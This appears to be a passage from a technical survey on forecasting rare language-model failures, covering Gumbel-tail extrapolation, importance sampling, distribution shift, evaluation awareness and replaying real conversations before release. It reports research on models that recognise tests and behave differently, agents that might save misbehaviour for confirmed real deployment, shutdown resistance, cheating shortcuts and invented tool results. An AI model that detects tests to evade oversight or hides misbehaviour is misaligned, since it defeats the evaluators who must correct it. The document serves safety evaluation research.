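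How smoothly systems generalise is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ between kinds of failure. A model's performance in related languages is evidence of how it will perform in an untested one, but a dangerous interaction between two particular drugs may not closely resemble anything in the test prompts. Smoothness is also a poor assumption if a system can recognise a test and behave differently in real use. Srivastava cites work on models with planted triggers, which shows that such systems can exist but not how often ordinary training produces them.

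A developer can partly check the assumption by leaving whole categories out of a test, predicting the failure rate on each from the others, and then measuring the actual rate. If the predictions are accurate for many languages, that supports making the same kind of prediction for a new language. It gives much less support for a prediction about the two drugs, because each held-out language contains thousands of ordinary questions and perhaps none about that pair.

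## Forecasting rare failures from the upper tail of tested inputs

A test that records only passes and failures doesn't show how close each prompt came to causing a failure, and some come much closer than others. Hydrologists face a similar problem when they estimate the height of a thousand-year flood from a century of river records. They extend the pattern of how height increases with rarity among the worst recorded floods. This approach belongs to *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, and Jones and colleagues apply it to language models.

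### How close a prompt comes to failure

The *elicitation probability* of a query is the probability that a model's answer to it shows a given behaviour. If the behaviour is a failure with a loss of 1, this probability equals ℓ(x), the average loss on that input.

Suppose two assistants each answer 1,000 prompts once and never fail. The worst prompt has an elicitation probability of one in a billion for the first assistant and one in 500 for the second. Their test records are identical, so the rule of three gives both the same upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, and only the elicitation probabilities distinguish them.

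Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully in the single-answer test, but only 64% with repeated sampling.

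Even 10,000 samples can't measure a probability of one in a billion. But a developer who cares about only one exact wording doesn't need to sample. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, so multiplying the probabilities of each successive word in the specified answer gives that answer's exact probability. This is fast, but it leaves out every other way of expressing the same harmful information.

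### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into an *elicitation score*,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1% has a score of −1.53, and 50% has a score of 0.37. Because the score can take any value, every forecast converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The *Gumbel-tail method* assumes that, for the highest scores, ln S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative slope a. The forecast takes four steps.

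1. Measure the elicitation probabilities of m test queries and convert them to scores.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate S at the i-th highest as i/(m + 1).
3. Fit a line to the ten values of ln S by least squares.
4. For n deployment queries, find the score that one query in n should exceed, which is −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

Suppose a developer tests 999 queries, and the ten highest elicitation probabilities are 1,000, 371, 201, 128, 90, 67, 51, 41, 34 and 28 per billion. The highest score is −2.63, with S = 1/1,000, and the tenth highest is −2.86, with S = 1/100. The fitted line has a slope of about −10 and an intercept of about −33.2.

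| Number of queries | Forecast of the highest score | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | −2.40 | 1 in 58,000 |
| 100,000 | −2.17 | 1 in 6,100 |
| 1 million | −1.94 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 billion | −1.24 | 1 in 32 |

None of the tested queries had more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, but the worst of a million queries should have a chance of about one in 1,000. The same line gives the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above any threshold, and about one in 59 million should be above 1%.

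Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. This chance can be high even if no single query is especially likely to cause a failure, because small chances add up over many queries.

With only ten points, a single query can change the forecast a lot. If the top query in the example had an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million, the forecast for a million queries would rise from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 36.

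### Forecasts for up to 90,000 queries

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for harmful information about 19 topics involving dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each topic, they had a language model write 100,000 queries, then calculated the probability that the tested model would respond to each query with one specified harmful answer. They fitted the line to sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models.

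The comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the scores, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to −ln p. It uses only the mean and standard deviation of the scores, so the experiment also compares extrapolation from two moments with extrapolation from the tail. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

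| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest elicitation probability, average error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Highest elicitation probability, share of underestimates | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries above a threshold, average error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, average error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail forecast of the highest probability was within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If this figure covers the same forecasts as the average error of 1.7, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the Gumbel-tail method's average error from 2.0 to 1.3 but barely improved the log-normal method.

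In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues counted any answer that contained a key piece of the harmful information. They estimated the probability of such an answer by sampling 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of only 0.17. They also forecast how often a model would choose misaligned actions, such as resisting a shutdown, in multiple-choice questions under different developer instructions. The Gumbel-tail method was more accurate on individual questions, but the two methods did about equally well when the researchers combined the answers to ten questions.

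### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

These forecasts take a lot of compute when a harmful answer can take many forms, because they require repeated sampling. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the compute needed. They keep the prompt fixed and weight the answers, so the density ratios can be calculated exactly. A developer who instead reweights test prompts to match real requests rarely knows the ratios.

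The researchers make an unsafe version of the model by changing its internal activations so that it refuses less often. They sample answers from this version and have another model judge which are harmful. Each harmful answer gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. The researchers add up these weights and divide by the total number of samples to estimate the original model's elicitation probability.

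Suppose the original model fails on a prompt once in 10,000 attempts. Five hundred ordinary samples would contain no failure 95% of the time. If the unsafe version fails half the time, about 250 of its 500 answers will be harmful. If each of those has a weight of 0.0002, the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001. In practice a few large weights can dominate the estimate, as they can with reweighted test results, so the researchers look for a version that fails often but otherwise stays close to the original.

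The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But Angell and colleagues could compare the two only on queries where at least one of 10,000 ordinary samples was harmful, so the comparison does not verify their smallest estimates. Their method also requires access to the model's weights, and any mistakes the judge makes affect the estimates.

They then used a language model to rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make the requests more effective. The rewording often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was about 1 in 200 billion for the original wording and 1 in 670 for the most effective rewrite. This is evidence against assuming that a model behaves similarly on similar inputs, at least for rare failures. A low elicitation probability for one prompt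 is weak evidence about other prompts with the same meaning.

Angell and colleagues could still predict the risk from new prompts using estimates for many tested ones. If F(τ) is the share of tested prompts with elicitation probabilities of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. They split the 7,725 rewrites at random, calculated F from 30% of them, and predicted the risk from the rest reasonably well. The test was favourable because a random split puts rewrites of nearly every original request in both parts. The formula gives a zero chance that a new prompt will exceed the highest probability among the tested prompts, so forecasting anything worse requires a model of the tail.

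In the forerunner of this work, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked how often a random input would make a model produce a particular word. Their models had one, two or four layers and always chose the most probable next word. They selected target words with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and measured the true probabilities using about 4.3 billion random inputs. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

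Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produce a given word, did better than fitting a distribution to the model's internal values or outputs and extrapolating. Wu and Hilton still see a role for extrapolation because a search can fail completely. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. Their experiments covered only inputs made of independently chosen words and outputs of a single word.

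Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that for the rarest words the search often finds nothing, so the estimate is exactly zero. Their method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, just as a one-in-a-million event can be split into six stages that each have a one-in-ten chance. It was often the most accurate method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted more, an extrapolation method from Wu and Hilton's study could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably prefer overestimates.

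### When the tail is not straight

The Gumbel distribution is one of three families that extreme value theory allows for the maximum of a very large number of independent draws. The other two describe heavier tails and tails with an upper limit. Some distributions fit none of the three. The theory also does not establish that the top ten of 1,000 scores already follow the limiting pattern. Jones and colleagues motivate their choice by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models, and rely mainly on how well the forecasts work as support.

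The shape of the tail matters more as the forecast extends further. Suppose we plot scores against the logarithm of S, the fraction of queries that exceed each score. We draw a line through the points for one query in 100 and one in 1,000, and extend it to one in a million. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the line reaches 5.4 standard deviations above the mean, but the true value is 4.8. If S is the inverse cube of the score, which gives a much heavier tail, the line reaches a score of 26, but the true value is 100.

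Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the fit has an error even when the tail is exactly straight. The method assumes that one query in m + 1 exceeds the top score of m queries. That score's actual rarity varies by chance and, on the logarithmic scale used for the fit, is on average greater than the method assumes. With ten points, this usually makes the forecast too high, which may partly explain why Jones and colleagues saw underestimates in only 34% of cases.

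Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The behaviour they forecast was starting a reply with an offensive word. They fitted the line to 44 prompts and repeated each forecast 200 times with new random draws. For all eleven models tested, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was typically too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the median underestimate ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, with no consistent trend as models grew.

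These test sets were less than half the size of the smallest that Jones and colleagues used. More data does not always make the forecast more accurate. In a related experiment with one of the models, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000.

### A separate cluster of dangerous inputs

The fit can also fail because the test set lacks the most dangerous kind of input. In the earlier example, suppose that one request in 100,000 asks about a particular pair of drugs, and that each such request has a 50% chance of causing a failure. There is a 99% chance that the 999 test queries include none of these requests, in which case the fitted line stays the same and still predicts a highest elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 among a million requests. But a million requests will almost certainly include at least one about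 that pair, so the true highest probability is at least 50%, about 500 times the forecast.

Using more of the top scores or a more flexible curve would not help, because the ordinary queries get the same scores whether or not the dangerous cluster exists. Srivastava's two systems likewise give identical test results. Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that no forecaster can predict the scores of rare inputs from those of common inputs if the common inputs carry little information about the rare ones.

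The cluster can make the forecast wrong even if tests and real requests come from the same distribution, as Jones and colleagues assume. If the distributions differ, a small distance between them does not help much. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance can both be as small as we like while the score exceeded by one request in N differs between the two distributions by any chosen amount. Their construction moves a fraction 2/N of the deployment inputs far into the tail, so TV is also at most 2/N. With a billion requests, a TV of two in a billion is enough for such a difference, and there is an 86% chance that at least one request comes from the part that moved.

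A limit W on the density ratio gives more protection, because real requests then exceed any given score at most W times as often as test queries do. The developer can allow for this by forecasting for W times as many queries. In the example, with W = 20, the developer would forecast for 20 million queries instead of one million, which raises the forecast from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 170. This corrects for the shift, but not for a curved tail or a test set that misses a rare cluster by chance.

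Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make its failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of training inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and rare adversarial prompts made it more likely to reveal the password. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much less likely. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training that barely changed the model reduced the error by a factor of about 3. The new test inputs were the same kinds as the training inputs, so these results do not show that training would help with an unknown pair of drugs.

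### Checking the forecast as use grows

The Gumbel-tail forecast gives a specific highest elicitation probability for each number of requests, so a developer can test it in real use. Real use could hardly refute the earlier TV bound of 5.01%, because very different failure rates satisfy it. To test the forecast, the developer can release the system gradually, measure the elicitation probabilities of real requests, and compare the highest with the forecast at each stage. Jones and colleagues suggest this kind of monitoring, and point out that refitting the line to recent requests would also make the forecast less vulnerable to changes in what users ask.

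In the example, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the first 300,000 requests will be about the dangerous pair of drugs. If one is, the developer would measure an elicitation probability of 50%, compared with the maximum of about 1 in 2,500 predicted by the line, and would know the forecast was wrong. Fixing the problem then could prevent most of the 5,000 failures expected from this question over a billion requests.

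By then, however, there is a 78% chance that the assistant has already failed on one of these questions. That may be acceptable for a failure the developer can correct, but not for one that must never happen. Jones and colleagues also have not checked forecasts that extrapolate this far. Their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets, while a billion requests is a million times larger than a test set of 1,000 queries.

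## Systems that can tell a test from real use

The tail forecasts assume that test queries and real requests come from the same distribution. Many language models can tell the two apart, so the distributions must differ in ways that a model can detect. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines *evaluation awareness* as the capability to make this distinction, and separately treats a model's propensity to consider whether it is being tested and to act on the answer. The capability alone weakens bounds that rely on a distance between the two distributions, but whether it makes test results misleading depends on the propensity.

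Covariate shift can hold even if a model behaves differently in tests, as long as x includes whatever gives the test away.

### Detection rates and total variation

Suppose a detector labels each input "test" or "real". It answers "test" for a fraction a of evaluation inputs and a fraction b of deployment inputs. The inputs it labels "test" form an event with probability a under P and b under Q. TV is the largest such difference for any event, so

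TV(P, Q) ≥ |a − b|.

The limit also holds if the detector answers partly at random. For each input, it then has some probability of answering "test". Because that probability is always between 0 and 1, its averages under P and Q can't differ by more than TV.

Williams and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a detector of this kind, giving it complete records of interactions and asking whether each came from a test or from real traffic. The tests included school mathematics problems, coding tasks and scenarios designed to elicit deception. The detector flagged between 98.9% and 100% of the records in every test category as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Even for the category with the lowest detection rate, TV is therefore at least 0.989 − 0.0538, or about 0.935. For an assistant with an evaluation error of 0.0001, the TV bound then allows at least 935 million failures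 in a billion requests.

The multiplicative bound is affected less, at least for that category. The detector left 1.1% of the test records and 94.62% of the real conversations unflagged, so some inputs must be at least 86 times as common in deployment as in the test. If no input's ratio exceeded 86, the failure rate could rise from 0.01% to at most 0.86%. Where the detector flagged every test record, the ratio could be infinite.

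Much of what the detector picked up may have no effect on safety. Most of the cues in its reasoning were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations it flagged, users were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. OpenAI also says many of its traditional evaluations use real traffic and don't have this problem, so the figures don't describe all of its testing.

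Williams and colleagues then applied the detector to replayed conversations, in which a model writes a new reply to a real user's earlier messages. The share it flagged was within a factor of 2.6 of the share for live traffic, so it was between about 2% and 14%. By the inequality above, TV is at least the difference between the two shares, which is no more than 0.09. The comparison sets no upper limit on TV, because another detector might find a difference that this one missed.

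Another of their measurements shows that a detector can miss much of the difference between tests and real use. In one group of alignment tests, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in only 1.2% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. These rates show only that TV is at least 0.012. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly, it recognised nearly all of those tests. A developer who relied on the model's unprompted statements would have thought that the two distributions might be close.

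The replay was also an easy case because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun. An unreleased model would have to continue its predecessor's conversations, and might detect that the earlier replies were not its own.

### From detection scores to distances

Researchers often report a single number, the *AUC* (area under the curve), instead of two rates. It is the probability that a detector gives a random test input a higher suspicion score than a random real one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

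We can turn this score into a limit on TV by splitting each distribution into a part that both share and a part that they do not. If TV is t, the shared part has probability 1 − t. Draw one test input and one real input independently. With probability (1 − t)², both come from the shared part, and then the detector can do no better than a coin toss. Otherwise it ranks them correctly at best every time. Therefore

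AUC ≤ 1 − ½(1 − t)², and so TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC)).

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to *EvalDetectBench*, the highest AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of AI agents. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead applied a linear classifier to the internal activations of six models. In every model, the classifier separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer.

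The same argument applies when a detector sees one test interaction and one real interaction and must pick the real one, but its success rate replaces the AUC. Williams and colleagues gave a model this task, using test interactions in which a coding agent worked with software tools simulated by another model. With a basic simulation, the detector picked the real interaction 88.4% of the time. This fell to 50.5% when the simulator could also consult the original interaction, a copy of the code from that time, and other records.

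| Comparison | Result | TV is at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional tests and ChatGPT traffic | 98.9% and 5.38% flagged | 0.935 |
| Agent transcripts | AUC 0.95 | 0.68 |
| All transcripts | AUC 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Prompts, read from internal activations | AUC 0.7 | 0.23 |
| Coding agents, basic tool simulation | 88.4% correct | 0.52 |
| Coding agents, full tool simulation | 50.5% correct | 0.005 |

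The rows cover different tests and different real interactions, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. Even the distance in the last row would allow 5 million failures in a billion requests, although a success rate of 50.5% is so close to chance that the true distance could be much smaller or much larger. Some of the detectors could also have been stronger. *EvalDetectBench*, for example, prompts models rather than training them for the task, to avoid overestimating their awareness.

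### Why a safe test differs from deployment

Better simulations bring the test and deployment distributions closer, but some AI safety researchers argue that a difference will always remain. Before release, the developer does not know whether an agent is safe, so the test has to prevent serious harm, for example by simulating payments and emails instead of sending them. But a useful deployment has to give the agent some real power. An agent that wanted to misbehave could behave well until it found signs that its actions had real consequences.

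Williams and colleagues point out that reconstructing every outside system an agent might touch can be infeasible, but that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms the test is meant to predict.

How widely the argument applies depends on what the system receives back from the world. When a chat assistant writes a single reply, a test prompt can be identical to a real one, and the consequences follow only after it has answered, so the assistant cannot detect the difference in power. A coding agent, however, may take hundreds of steps, each returning a file, an error message or a web page that a simulator could get wrong.

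An agent can do serious damage even if it rarely recognises deployment. Suppose it becomes certain that a task is real in only 1 of 10,000 real tasks and never in a test, and that it misbehaves only when certain. Its failure rate is 0 in testing and 0.0001 in deployment. TV could be as low as 0.0001, which would make the TV bound exact. But a billion tasks would still give the agent 100,000 opportunities to misbehave, and it could save its misbehaviour for those where it could do the most damage. The average failure rate is a poor measure of this danger, for the same reason that it is a poor measure of the danger from rare fatal doses.

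Measuring awareness before release runs into the same obstacle. A developer can build a mock test and a mock deployment and check whether the model tells them apart. But both have to be safe, so a capable model could correctly identify both as tests and still misbehave after release. The developer would need to show that the mock pair is easier to tell apart than the real pair, and a single overlooked clue can invalidate that argument, such as a date a year in the future when the tests never included one.

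### Using human testers to limit awareness

The same researchers propose a partial remedy for systems no more capable than human experts. Trusted people, with help from AI tools, would do the exploring that is too dangerous for the untrusted model. They would work in two kinds of environment, one resembling the evaluation and one with real powers, such as internet access and the ability to run jobs on a computing cluster. They would try to work out which kind they were in, for example by checking whether the tools returned realistic information.

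Language models are often better than people at picking up subtle clues in text, so the developer would also train the model as a classifier on labelled transcripts of the testers' sessions. The researchers think a model of this ability probably could not resist such training, so it could not easily hide what it had noticed. If neither the testers nor the classifier could tell the environments apart, that would be some evidence that the model could not either. A developer could start with simpler checks, such as training a classifier on the prompts alone or on transcripts from a model already in use, and discard the tests that fail them.

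One gap, which the proposal acknowledges, is that the classifier reads the transcripts only after people have decided where to look. A model that picked up a faint clue early could use it to choose its next step, and might find evidence that no human tester would have sought. The proposal also says that the method would not work for systems far more capable than people, and that a good result would not rule out a deceptive model, which might rely on other differences between tests and real use.

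One critic objected that a system needs only one opportunity for a severe attack, so it can wait for a situation that nobody could plausibly fake, such as an environment with too many other agents and too much detail to be a simulation. Testers who see far fewer than a billion situations can't tell how convincing the most convincing of a billion will be. If they found no unmistakable signs of real use in 10,000 independent sessions drawn from deployment, then by the rule of three, up to 3 in 10,000 real sessions could still contain such signs, or 300,000 in a billion.

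The passage of time is another possible clue. People notice how long a reply takes, while a language model sees only text, so the authors expected this difference to favour the human testers. The critic replied that a capable model could consult system clocks or program logs. The testers could fake those too, but they would have to get each fake right.

Another suggestion was to give the model tests ranging from obvious to highly realistic and find where it stops recognising them as tests. If it recognises the obvious ones, its failure to recognise the realistic ones is stronger evidence that it can't tell them from real use. This works only if the model answers honestly. A model that anticipated the experiment could pretend to be fooled beyond a certain level of realism, although that would be harder than recognising a test.

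### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* argues that evaluation awareness compromises the conclusions people draw from tests unless developers take steps against it. How large the error is, and in which direction, depends on how much the model's behaviour changes. Let u be the average loss on inputs the model takes for real use and f the average loss on inputs it takes for tests, and assume that each average is the same in evaluation and deployment. If the model takes a fraction a of evaluation inputs and b of deployment inputs for tests, then

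R(Q) − R(P) = (a − b)(u − f).

The TV bound must cover the worst case, where u − f is 1. If the model behaves equally well either way, u − f is 0 and the test predicts the failure rate exactly, no matter how easy the test is to recognise.

A small difference can still matter. Suppose the assistant fails on 1% of the inputs it takes for real and on none of the others. Suppose also that it takes inputs for real as often as the detector does, using the detector's lowest rate for test prompts and its rate for live traffic. The assistant will then fail on 0.011% of test prompts, which is close to the rate assumed throughout, and on 0.95% of real requests, which is 86 times the test rate.

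In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they compared did worse in evaluations than in real use, some of them substantially. This is the opposite of the fear behind this example, that models behave better in tests. The study looked at long tasks in which an agent comes across something relevant to safety, such as a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, and has to decide how to respond. It compared each model's success rate in evaluations with its success rate on real decisions that test a comparable distinction. A developer who took those evaluation results at face value would have overestimated the failure rate in use.

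The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing. An agent that mistook a restriction for a test of its persistence, for instance, might try to get around the restriction. To find out whether such ideas affect behaviour, Hsu and Arnesen changed what they told the agents. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate. Naming the correct objective and naming an incorrect one moved the rate substantially in opposite directions.

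The first of these results is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the agents already recognised the evaluation, telling them so added nothing, and their behaviour would stay the same whether or not recognition mattered. The experiment compares a suspected test with an announced one, but the developer wants to compare a test with real use. The effect of naming an objective is more informative, because it shows that a model's interpretation of a test can change the result.

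*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* supports the same conclusion. It sorted the reasoning of one model, Qwen3-32B, by whether it treated the user as testing the model's ability to follow instructions or testing its limits. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the test as one of ability. Counting both kinds of reasoning together as awareness would hide this difference.

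Some other models do appear to behave better when told that they are being tested. *WARP* studied web-browsing agents that may encounter malicious instructions hidden in web pages, covering six leading models and four published benchmarks, with 4,608 interactions in total. On one benchmark, telling the models explicitly that the task was an evaluation reduced the attack success rate by 10.9 percentage points, while an unrelated statement of the same length did not reduce it. Even without being told, the models classified more than half of the interactions on every benchmark as evaluations, so the measured attack success rates may already have been lower than those in real use.

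*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a larger effect in a small experiment. In one environment that tempts a model to cheat, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the rate may have fallen partly because the prompt named the objective, in line with Hsu and Arnesen's finding.

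Because these two versions differ, a developer can't assume that one model's response to tests will carry over to the next. Yet developers more often report how frequently a model recognises tests than how much this changes its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's reporting on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, its internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But according to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much. The 43% gives some information about a in the formula above, but the forecast error also depends on b and on u − f.

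A test can mislead evaluators even when the model doesn't detect it. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a model that designs a company's security systems in a realistic test and believes the work is real. If the actual job differs from the one in the test, the model may act differently there. The assumption that u and f are the same in both settings would then fail, and a detection rate of zero would not rule this out.

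When TV is 0.935, the developer therefore can't derive a useful ceiling from the test score, but has no reason yet to think the score is wrong. The experiments suggest that u − f can be negative for some agents and perhaps as high as 0.27 for one model in one environment. A few hundred runs can reveal differences that large, but rare failures require far more. A developer would need about 235,000 runs with a statement about testing, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the statement halves a failure rate of 2 in 10,000 at the usual 5% significance level.

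## Forecasts checked against deployed systems

A developer can check how well a test predicts behaviour in use by recording a forecast before release and counting the failures afterwards. Researchers at OpenAI did this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the GPT-5 series. They based their forecasts on real conversations rather than on prompts written or selected for a test.

### Benchmarks and ordinary traffic

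Kaur measured how much two public safety benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, differ from what people ordinarily ask. The comparison used 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large set of real chatbot conversations. Kaur scored the similarity of prompts by the words they contain and, separately, by a neural network's representation of their meaning. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 by words and 0.19 by meaning. Their similarity to user queries was about a third as high, at 0.057 by words and 0.055 by meaning.

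Kaur also calculated the maximum mean discrepancy and a version of the Wasserstein distance. The benchmarks were between 0.014 and 0.020 from the user queries, and between 0.014 and 0.022 from each other. These small distances depend on how the analyst represents the text, and a developer can't use them in place of TV. AdvBench consists entirely of harmful requests, so if at most 5% of ordinary queries are harmful, the TV between AdvBench and ordinary queries is at least 0.95.

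However, Kaur limits this conclusion to ordinary traffic. Deployed systems also face deliberate attacks, some of them in code or disguised as role play. A benchmark of harmful requests could be far from everyday questions but close to those attacks, as its designers intended. Checking this would take a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knew of none and considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the benchmarks.

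A large distance also doesn't show that a benchmark predicts badly. Williams and colleagues tested prediction directly, using OpenAI's Challenging Prompts benchmark, which consists of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. They looked at nine kinds of disallowed content over the three successive releases after GPT-5 (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). The rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the benchmark predicted the direction of the change in seven of them, about as often as a coin toss would.

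Three of the six errors concerned extremist content. All four models passed every benchmark prompt on extremism, so the benchmark showed no change. In real use, the failure rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 answers with GPT-5 to 2.0, 0.8 and then 4.6 with its successors.

A benchmark score can also change when nothing relevant has changed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the share of acceptable answers to challenging prompts about hate fell from 94.3% with GPT-5.4 to 86.8% with GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate hateful text, and its rules allow such translations.

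### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues studied an alternative called *Deployment Simulation*, which replays real conversations with a new model. For example, if a user asked GPT-5.2 about ibuprofen, got an answer, and then asked about the dose for a child, GPT-5.4 writes a new answer to the second question. The researchers do this for a random sample of recent conversations. An automated grader then checks each new answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Of these, 11 involve disallowed content, and most of the others are forms of deception, such as inventing web search results.

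The forecast for each misbehaviour is the share of answers that show it. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rate of each misbehaviour with its forecast.

They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software, so the forecasts are little guide to how the models behave when, for example, a lawyer uploads a contract.

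For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made their forecasts retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes therefore could not have influenced the April forecasts, which the main results use. But a developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March version.

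### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 cases (92%), while the benchmark was right in seven. The sample is small, and even if the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the simulation's true accuracy would run from 64% to nearly 100%. When the researchers included the other kinds of misbehaviour, its accuracy on changes of at least a factor of 1.5 was 84%.

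The forecast rates were also fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error factor of 1.5 across all forecasts. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

None of the bounds in the earlier sections is nearly this precise. The actual rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 answers. With a TV of only 0.01, the total variation bound would allow increases of up to 1,000 per 100,000 in each rate.

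A developer with an older model in use can make a much simpler forecast, that every rate will stay the same. The table compares this forecast with the simulation for six kinds of misbehaviour, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Simulated rate, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
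| Stating facts it believes to be false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results three times as often as its predecessor. But across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation's median error, calculated from the published rates, was a factor of about 1.47, compared with 1.53 for reusing the predecessor's rates. Its largest error was a factor of 21, compared with 5 for reusing the old rates.

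Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would do better than the old rates. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of cases. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours but slightly worse on average, so the data did not support the hypothesis. The simulation had scored better on average until the researchers corrected a copying error in the registered data, which gave one of the old rates as 74 instead of 268.

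The paper offers two explanations. Many rates hardly changed between the two models, which made the old rates hard to beat as forecasts, and the simulation has a fixed bias. For harassment, for example, replay estimated about 37 cases per 100,000 for both models, while the actual rates were 56 and 63.

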